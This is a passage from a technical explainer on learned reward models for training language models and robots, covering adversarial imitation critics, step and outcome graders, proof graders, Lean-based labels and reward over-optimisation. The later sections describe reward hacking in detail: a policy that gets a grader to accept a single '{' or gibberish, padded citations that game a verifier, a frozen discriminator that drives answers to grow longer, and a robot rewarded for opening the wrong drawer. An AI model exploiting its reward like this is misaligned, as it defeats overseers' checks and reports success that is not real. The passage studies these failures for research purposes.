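In the first use, the model writes 16 solutions and the critic picks the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice among the 16 in 26 of 27 combinations of model, questions and level of detail. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the Qwen2.5 policy that token-level training had damaged, but its accuracy still reached only 55.7%. When the same model was trained with whole-answer rewards, the critic's selection raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.8%.

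A simpler method is to choose the most common final answer. With 16 solutions from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, this majority vote raised accuracy by 15.6 points, compared with 11.3 for the whole-answer critic. Weighting each vote by the critic's reward raised accuracy by 16.4 points. With two solutions, a majority vote can't break a tie, so it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 6.0 for the critic. Critics also worked on questions they had not trained on. One trained on medical questions raised accuracy in choosing arithmetic solutions by 12.1 points, as much as one trained on arithmetic.

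The second use is to find where a solution goes wrong. The researchers took correct GSM8K solutions, changed one operator or number in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in reward from one token to the next. Their best reported result is 86.1%, for an interval-level critic that had to come within seven tokens of the change, but chance would score 56% on that test. The results on a stricter test are more impressive, with token-level critics coming within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of solutions, against about 12% by chance.

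However, the inserted errors were of the same kinds as the corruptions in the critic's training data. For mistakes that models make on their own, Fanconi and colleagues show examples in which the reward falls at the first wrong step, but give no success rate.

### A critic that compares two answers

In November 2025, Cai and colleagues made the critic a reasoning model too. Their method, RARO, needs only questions and expert answers. The policy writes its reasoning and then an answer. The critic receives the question and the answer, but not the policy's reasoning, and writes its own reasoning before giving a verdict.

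The derivation starts from the maximum-entropy model with one change, which is that an answer's probability also depends on how likely the original language model was to give it:

P(answer) = P₀(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

P₀ is the original model's probability, and β controls how far the policy may move from the original model. As in guided cost learning, the gradient raises the reward of expert answers and lowers that of the policy's answers. If the reward is the probability that the critic attributes an answer to the expert, this gradient equals that of ordinary reinforcement learning in which the critic receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict. The same algorithm can therefore train the policy and the critic, and one language model plays both roles.

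Judging one answer at a time worked poorly. As the policy approaches the expert, the critic can only guess, and the policy's reward becomes random. Cai and colleagues therefore give the critic both answers to the same question, without saying which is the expert's, and allow it to declare a tie. These are the rewards for the two mathematical tasks:

| Verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
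|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

If the two answers are equally good, guessing earns the critic 0.5 on average and a tie earns 0.55. The critic gains by picking an answer only if it has more than a 55% chance of being right. When the critic declares a tie, the policy gets a steady 0.6 for matching the expert instead of a random 0 or 1.

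### Results with and without a checker

Cai and colleagues used three tasks, two of which have exact checkers, to measure how much is lost without one. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. For DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems, they used only the final answers. The third task, writing poems, has no checker. The experts were published poets, and GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem was better than theirs. All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

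| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Wins against poets, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.0% | 29.6% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7% | 35.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward from the model's own probability of the expert answer | 2.2% | 37.7% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 41.3% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Exact checker as reward | 57.7% | 50.9% | 66.2% | – |

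On Countdown, the critic did almost as well as the checker. On DeepMath, training the 7B model with a checker added 22 points, while training with the critic added 13. The critic probably fell further behind on DeepMath because checking a Countdown answer takes only arithmetic, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. The critic is the same model as the policy, so it can be no better at this.

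The Countdown model also learned to search. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried 19 combinations, marking whether each result was too high or too low, before it found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). When Cai and colleagues doubled its reasoning limit without further training, its accuracy rose to 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed at 40.7% at every limit.

After training, the critic can choose among answers in a knockout tournament. Choosing from 16 answers to each DeepMath problem this way raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

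The method depends on several safeguards. On DeepMath with the 1.5B model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time, to 38.6% without the tie option, and to 35.9% when the critic gave verdicts without reasoning, because it then output a tie every time. Without a store of old answers, accuracy fell to 35.4%, slightly below fine-tuning. The policy cycled through old tricks that the critic no longer detected, until the critic again output only ties.

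Each training step takes 15% to 32% longer than with an exact checker, and RARO needs more steps. Both R-AIRL and RARO still used some correct answers in these tests, because the researchers chose which saved version of each model to keep by its accuracy on separate validation questions.

### Does the critic learn style or correctness?

Fanconi and colleagues tested the worry about origin directly in their R-AIRL experiments. They first trained a critic on GSM8K with all the expert's solutions labelled good and all the policy's labelled bad, and then added their two safeguards. The middle column of the table gives the chance that the critic scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one, which would be 50% if the critic guessed.

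| Critic's training data | Correct solution scored higher | Accuracy of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert against policy | 62% | 31% |
| Policy's matching answers moved to the good side | 77% | 56% |
| Corrupted expert solutions added | 78% to 85% | 56% to 58% |

The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 for the naive critic to 0.54 with both safeguards, while its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The objection is therefore right about the naive method, which mostly failed to learn correctness. Most of the improvement came from matching final answers, which isn't possible for tasks without one, such as writing an essay or a financial analysis.

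RARO has no explicit matching step, but DeepMath's short answers give much the same protection. An answer such as "π" has almost no style, and a correct answer from the policy will often be identical to the expert's, so the critic can't tell them apart. In one example, the critic solved an integral itself before choosing between two answers. The policy's gains on DeepMath also can't come from style, because an exact checker measured them.

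The poems have neither protection. The critic's published comparison of two poems is hard to follow and faults one for "non-explicit time markers". The critic's rewards also swung up and down during training, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it may prefer very different answers at different stages. GPT-5's verdicts suggest that the poems improved, but the poems may only have moved closer to a style that GPT-5 likes, although style is at least part of what the experts were demonstrating.

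Keeping the discriminator fixed makes the problem worse. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learned a reward for general requests from eight named features of an answer, including its length, so they could see what the discriminator relied on. It gave higher rewards to longer answers. When they froze it and trained a fine-tuned model on the reward, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator usually rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own. When they kept retraining the discriminator on the model's latest answers, the length stayed near 648 tokens. Another language model preferred the resulting answers to the original model's in 85.8% of decided comparisons, against 58.1% with the frozen reward. Leaving length out of the features worked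 about as well, but requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) continues in RARO's direction. Its entire reward comes from a judge that receives only the question and the answer. For tasks with a checker, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead uses the checker to reward correctness and a discriminator to reward closeness to the human demonstrations. The discriminator is therefore meant to learn the experts' style.

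## Grading mathematical solutions with models trained on correctness labels

R-AIRL and RARO learn their rewards from expert solutions. A reward network can also learn from a model's own attempts, if people or programs label them right or wrong. A success classifier for written solutions, called a verifier or grader, takes a problem and a solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct.

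### Labels for answers and labels for steps

The labels can apply to the final answer or to each step. An example from Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, shows the difference. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use every two days? A language model's solution had two steps:

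1. He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. "There are 2 days in a day", so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks.

The answer is right, so the final-answer label is 1. Someone checking the steps would label the first 1 and the second 0.

An outcome grader learns from final-answer labels, which a program can produce by comparing each answer with the known one. The grader outputs a probability p after every token, and every token gets the label y of the whole solution:

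outcome loss = average of (p − y)² over the tokens

Cross-entropy works about equally well here. A step grader is trained on solutions in which each step has its own label. It outputs a probability after each step, and its loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all the steps.

Suppose a grader scores the two mask steps 0.9 and 0.3. The step loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.7, or 0.46, and training on it lowers the second score further because that step is labelled incorrect. Training on the outcome loss would raise the second score because the final answer is right. When the final answer is wrong, training on the outcome label also lowers the scores of correct steps before the mistake, and the grader has to learn to locate the mistake without step labels.

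Comparing whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number, such as their product or minimum. If a step grader gives three steps 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, the product is 0.56 and the minimum is 0.60. The product is the probability that all the steps are correct, provided that each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are. It penalises long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 have a product of 0.60 but a minimum of 0.95.

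### Early graders, 2021 to 2023

The basic designs date from when language models still struggled with school arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced the GSM8K problems and used them to train an outcome grader. A fine-tuned model generated 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, and a program labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. For each test problem, the grader picked one of 100 new solutions. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without a grader.

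Accuracy improved as the grader had more solutions to choose from, up to about 400 per problem, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the grader mistakenly scored highly. They also found that a small grader worked well with a large model that wrote the solutions, and suspected that the grader relied on rough cues rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly.

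Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on the same problems. Their annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. For the results in the table, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and one was chosen by majority vote or with a grader's help. The last column shows what share of the solutions with a right answer contain a wrong step.

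| How the model learned | How it chose a solution | Wrong answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right final answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Reward for a right final answer | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward from an outcome grader | Outcome grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
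| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the model rewarded for final answers was right almost as often as the fine-tuned one, but it reached more of its right answers through faulty reasoning. Replacing the exact reward with an outcome grader reduced both wrong answers and right answers with faulty reasoning, even though the grader had learned from the same final-answer labels. The grader's outputs agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a valid step is easier for a network than working out the answer.

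They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. The figures for wrong steps are also rough, because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if only mistakes marked by both raters counted, and rise to 22.8% if a mark from either rater were enough.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, collected far more step labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K. Labellers mostly saw solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current grader, because labels on these would improve the grader most. They stopped labelling each solution at the first wrong step.

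The step grader chose a correct solution from 1,860 candidates for 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome grader and 69.6% for a majority vote. Scoring each solution by the minimum of its step scores instead of their product lowered the step grader's result to 77.6%. The two graders had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment where both kinds of grader were trained on the same solutions, with the large step grader supplying the labels instead of humans.

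The step grader still missed some errors, such as a claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it repeats every 10. Lightman and colleagues used it only to choose among finished solutions from a fixed model, and they didn't test training a policy on its scores.

Human step labels are expensive, so later projects generated step labels automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method: a model completes the solution many times from each step, and the step's label depends on how many completions reach the right answer. If six of eight completions succeed after step 3 but none succeed after step 4, step 4 is probably wrong. The method needs a known final answer, and it can miss the mistake in the mask problem because a model can easily get from "2 days in a day" to the correct answer, 12.

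### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model without any of these graders. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward for the first version, R1-Zero, as the sum of two rule-based parts. The first is for accuracy, which a program checks by comparing the final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, by running the code on a set of tests. The second is for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

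As with R-AIRL, training compares the model's answers to the same question, here 16, and adjusts the model according to

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers are right and get 1 while the rest get 0, the right ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. On AIME 2024, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

DeepSeek says it avoided learned graders, whether for outcomes or steps, mainly because it had found them "susceptible to reward hacking" in large training runs. It adds that retraining the grader to keep up would take a lot of computation and complicate the training.

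Grading mistakes matter more at the scale of R1-Zero's training, which used more than five million answers (512 at each of 10,400 steps). A policy in training also changes in response to a grader's mistakes, unlike the fixed model in Lightman and colleagues' test. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on step graders can exploit their systematic flaws. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the step grader with a program that checks each operation against its declared types.

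R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and its rule-based reward did not discourage either problem. For the final model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek used neural reward models for general requests, because rules could not determine whether an answer was helpful or harmless. It trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The language model's last training stage had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek included general requests and preference-based rewards only in the final 400, because it found that training on them for longer could lead the model to exploit the rewards.

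### A grader for written proofs

Checking the final answer isn't enough to grade a proof, because the theorem already states the conclusion and only the argument needs to be judged. Models trained on final-answer rewards often write invalid proofs and then rate them as valid. For this reason, DeepSeek returned to learned graders ten months after R1. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader for proofs and used its scores as the reward for a model that writes proofs.

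They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader is a language model that lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

1 − |grader's score − mathematician's score|

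provided that its reply has the required format. If the mathematician gave 0, the grader gets 0.5 for a score of 0.5 and nothing for a score of 1.

A grader can receive this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the errors it lists don't exist. Mathematicians therefore also scored the grader's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on these scores to judge whether the listed errors exist and justify the grade. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score.

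The analyses' average quality score from the meta-verifier rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed equally accurate. The increase may overstate the real improvement, because the grader was trained to score highly with the same meta-verifier.

The proof writer has to produce a proof and an evaluation of it in the grader's format. Its reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score, and m is the quality of the self-evaluation. The table shows the reward when m is 1.

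| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The writer earns more by admitting a flaw than by hiding it, and most by repairing it before it answers.

As the writer improves, its errors become harder to spot, and the grader needs new labels to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

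1. The grader analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports an error, also several times, and a majority decides whether the error is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a real error, it gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to mathematicians.

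Repetition helps because a single analysis can easily miss a subtle error. If each analysis had a 20% chance of finding it, independently of the others, 16 analyses would find it 97% of the time. But they all come from the same model, so repetition won't help with a kind of error the model never recognises. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and the researchers report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

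For each of the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 analyses, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

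These grades are the best evidence that the writer had learned to prove theorems rather than to write proofs that its grader wrongly accepts. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 analyses, and where the model failed, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proof. The sample is only 24 problems from three competitions. Some other results, including a comparison with GPT-5, are weaker evidence because they rely on the system's own grader.

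*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a smaller project, used an existing language model as the grader instead of training one. The grader marked each solution from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for the problem, and these marks were the reward. Partial marks give the model being trained something to learn from when none of its attempts is fully correct.

The resulting 4-billion-parameter model improved from 33.3% to 44.9% on one set of proof problems, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on another. Gemini 3 Pro graded both sets. A member of the team reviewed a sample of the proofs and found no clear reward exploitation, though Gemini was occasionally a little generous. The reviewer rejected one Olympiad proof because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps, while Gemini had given it a much higher grade.

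Learned graders sometimes fail in this way. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites work by Dang and colleagues in which a system kept revising a proof until its writer and its grader both accepted a wrong solution as essentially correct.

### Exact checkers and their limits

An exact checker doesn't make this kind of mistake, but its verdict covers only what it checks.

| Checker | What a pass means | What it can miss |
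|---|---|---|
| Answer match | The final answer equals the known one | Wrong steps, as in the mask problem |
| Unit tests | The program gives the right output for the tested inputs | Errors on other inputs |
| Proof checker | The formal proof establishes the formal statement | A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem |
| Learned grader | The grader found no serious error | Errors that look convincing |

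Proof checkers such as Lean are the strongest of the exact checkers. Lean takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language, and checks every step by the rules of logic. A proof that passes is correct, regardless of its length or author. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also uses Lean's result for each tactic, a command that carries out a proof step, as a step-level reward that needs no human labels.

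Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what a mathematician meant. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that some official statements in standard test sets didn't match the original problems. Its system therefore uses a language model to compare the meaning of the formal and informal versions, so a learned grader is again needed for the part that Lean doesn't cover. When the system writes a proof, another check ensures that it hasn't changed the theorem, since it could otherwise pass by proving something easier.

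The other obstacle is translation. Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, and turning it into Lean takes expert effort.

### Using Lean to train a grader

An exact checker can also supply the labels for a learned grader. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) uses Lean for this. By then, AI systems were already solving long-standing open problems, and checking their proofs had become a bottleneck. A language model writes each step of a proof in both ordinary English and Lean, without seeing Lean's response. Lean then checks the formal version. The steps before the first failure get the label "correct", and the failed step and all later ones get "incorrect".

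A step can also fail because of an error in the Lean code even though the mathematics is correct. A second model looks for such cases and tries once to repair them. The method produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotators.

The grader learns from the English text alone. For a proof with an error, its reward is

0.7 × (share of correct steps recognised) × (share of incorrect steps recognised) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right

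Suppose steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are incorrect and the grader flags only step 6. It recognises all the correct steps and half the incorrect ones, so its reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. The step reward multiplies these two shares so that the grader can't earn it by giving every step the same label.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same small model, Qwen3 4B, on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. The table gives scores on four tests. The tests use different measures, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

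| Grader | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| Trained on human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no special training | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no special training | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 |

The labels in LeanPRM-Bench come from the same procedure as the training data, so the gains on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence that the Lean labels helped. Training on human labels gave better results on ProcessBench. One difference is that ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, whereas Lean rejects any step that the formal proof doesn't justify.

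The Lean labels also contain many errors, because Lean checks the formal step exactly but its result is often the wrong label for the English sentence beside it. In a blind check of an early version of the data, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no mistake in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the proofs whose first failure seemed to lie in the Lean code. Claude still judged 13 of 30 steps sampled from the two largest remaining groups of failures to be sound.

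Large general models are still better graders than the small specialised ones, but they are far from reliable. The score on IMO-GradingBench is the average of a grader's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 85.4%, so it would misjudge about one proof in seven if correct and incorrect proofs were equally common.

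## Why an accurate reward network can still train a bad policy

A reward network can ruin a policy even when it is much more accurate than a grader that misjudges one proof in seven. Suppose a robot has to insert a memory card, and its success classifier is tested on 10,000 different failure states and wrongly passes 1% of them. If the robot can reliably reach just one of those 100 states, such as a card resting on the slot at a certain angle, it gets full reward on every attempt and never inserts the card.

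The 1% is an average over the test states, but reinforcement learning changes how often each state occurs by making the highest-scoring ones more frequent. The damage also depends on how often the robot succeeds at the start of training. The table assumes that the classifier labels every real success and 1% of failures as successes, and that training makes all rewarded attempts more frequent by the same factor until only those remain.

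| Real successes before training | False successes before training | Real successes after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9% |

The same classifier does little harm to a policy that already succeeds fairly often but severely harms one that almost never succeeds. Real training doesn't preserve the proportions of outcomes exactly, and the policy can end up producing only the outcome that is easier to reach.

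Learned graders often make far more mistakes than this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a language model that had 33.6% false positives when grading answers to mathematics problems. A specialised reward model had only 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct answers.

### Error, coverage and regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) give the general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: a reward network can fit its training data closely and still produce a policy with high regret. What matters besides the error is coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the states that a policy visits. A short calculation shows why. If regret is the loss in average true reward per step, then

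regret ≤ (K + K*) × ε

Here ε is the reward network's average error on its training data. K is the largest ratio between how often the trained policy visits a state and how often that state occurs in the data, and K* is the same ratio for the best policy. The network's estimate of average reward can be off by at most Kε for the trained policy and K*ε for the best policy. Since the trained policy scores at least as high as the best policy under the learned reward, its true average reward can be lower than the best policy's by at most (K + K*)ε.

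With an average error of 0.01 and ratios of 2, the regret is at most 0.04. But if the trained policy spends all its time in a state that makes up one in 10,000 of the data, K is 10,000 and the limit exceeds 100, which is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the data cover every state, a low enough average error does guarantee low regret, but with 10,000 equally common states, the error would have to be below 0.000005 to keep the regret under 0.1. Nobody knows K before training, and training tends to raise it.

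### Measured reward rises while true reward falls

Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the learned reward still rises but the true reward falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it for language models. People can't score every answer during training, so a reward network with 6 billion parameters replaced them. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller networks learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimised a language model against a small network and measured the true reward with the large one.

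They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy makes its own answers than the original policy did. Two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

choosing the best of n answers: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial improvement and β the decline. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, choosing the best of n answers would give the largest gain, 1.25, at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain would be back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also fit results for up to 60,000. Larger reward networks and more comparisons led to higher true rewards, but networks trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than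 chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of data. The best achievable gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, but only until the divergence reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data therefore raises that limit by only about 2.3.

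Both studies used rewards learned from comparisons. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar rise and fall with a grader trained on correctness labels. A program first compared each answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and the grader rechecked the answers that the program rejected. Fine-tuning a small language model as the grader raised its precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of right answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

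The better grader trained a worse policy. The policy's reward surged after about 450 training iterations, but its correctness, as judged by GPT-4o, later fell steeply. It had learned to output a single symbol such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the grader accepted. Even the best saved version of the policy averaged 55.6% on the test problems, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the grader without fine-tuning and 55.0% for the one trained with the program alone.

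The exploited grader was fine-tuned and wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Another fine-tuned grader, which gave its verdict directly, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can steer written reasoning, and that giving only a verdict leaves less to manipulate. The grader without fine-tuning was not exploited during training either. Simple tricks fooled it in separate tests, though, so the policy may have been too weak to find them.

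*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar V, 2026) uses a task whose true reward a program can calculate, so no judge is needed. In the task, a language model applies access rules and cites its reasons for each decision. When the training reward checked only whether the reasons were sufficient, the model padded its answers with extra reasons. The training reward ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

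Rewards learned from demonstrations have the same weakness. When Wiliński and colleagues kept their discriminator frozen, the model's answers grew longer and longer. In robotics, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-assembly task on which the reward from a vision-language model kept rising although the robot never succeeded. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), the question of how far engineers can optimise a robot policy before the learned reward stops tracking success at the task is still "largely undeveloped".

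### When success and exploitation rise together

A falling success rate would alert the engineers, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the success rate rose too. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it failed but opened the upper drawer further. The table shows the change in percentage points after training with different rewards.

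| Reward | Middle drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer had seemed accurate. On the initial policy's attempts, a random success had an 85% chance of scoring above a random failure. But most failures were attempts in which little happened, and Robometer recognised these easily. Opening the wrong drawer made up 17% of the failures, and against these a success had only a 54% chance of scoring higher. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two groups:

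0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for attempts with the wrong drawer and 0.32 for all attempts. Under gentle optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer attempts both averaged above 0.32, so both became more common.

Engineers can apply this rule before training by letting the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, labeling the outcomes, and comparing the average reward for each outcome. Luo and colleagues made seven correct predictions this way, and the rule also fitted two experiments they had already run. In a stacking task, they used it to identify the one arrangement of blocks in which training on Robometer then raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. Applying the rule takes far fewer attempts than a training run of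 5,040, but someone has to define the wrong outcome, and the initial policy has to produce it at least occasionally.

The policies behaved similarly on a real robot arm, where training on Robometer in simulation raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Luo and colleagues fixed the reward by re-rendering the simulator's images so that every object not named in the instruction appeared in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then earned no reward, and the wrong-drawer rate on the real arm was 10.8%.

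### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Training a policy is a slow way to test a reward, and a bad result may be the fault of the training algorithm. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that compares two reward functions directly. It first removes any potential shaping by standardising each reward:

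standardised reward = reward + γ × (average reward from the next state) − (average reward from the present state) − γ × (overall average reward)

It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a set of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Suppose a robot's task is to keep a mug on a coaster, and the true reward is 1 for every step that ends with the mug there. Two networks, A and B, have learned different rewards. The table weights each possible step equally and uses γ = 1.

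| Step | True reward | Network A | Network B | True reward and A, standardised | B, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off, stays off | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Off, put on | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| On, taken off | 0 | −3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| On, stays on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Network A's average reward is 2 when starting from "off", −1 when starting from "on" and 0.5 overall, so the reward for putting the mug on becomes 4 − 1 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. After standardising, A is identical to the true reward, so its distance is 0. B's correlation with the true reward is 0, so its distance is 0.71.

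Ordinary error would rank B above A, even though B trains a worse policy. B gives the correct reward for three of the four steps, but a policy gets the most reward from it by repeatedly taking the mug off the coaster and putting it back, so the mug is off half the time. A is wrong by 3 on two steps and still trains the right policy, because its errors are pure shaping.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a simulated point must get around a wall. They calculated each reward's distance from the true reward using steps from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of both. Then they trained new policies on each reward and measured the policies' return under the true reward.

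| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | True return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 |
| Learned from recorded reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
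| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distance correctly indicated that both AIRL rewards were poor, even though the policies trained alongside them had scored −5.4 and −5.1. Fu and colleagues had successfully trained new policies on a state-only reward in this kind of maze, so AIRL's results may depend heavily on training details.

The main limit of such distance measures is that, like test scores, they provide no information about states missing from the data. The researchers built Mirage by adding a large false reward at a place that neither the expert nor the random policy often visits. It looks almost perfect on the expert's steps but trains a terrible policy.

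EPIC also guarantees an upper bound on regret, but the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and a coverage ratio of 10, it equals 16,000 times the EPIC distance times the typical size of the reward. At a distance of 0.03, the bound is 480 times the typical reward size, although the return can't exceed 100 times the largest reward.

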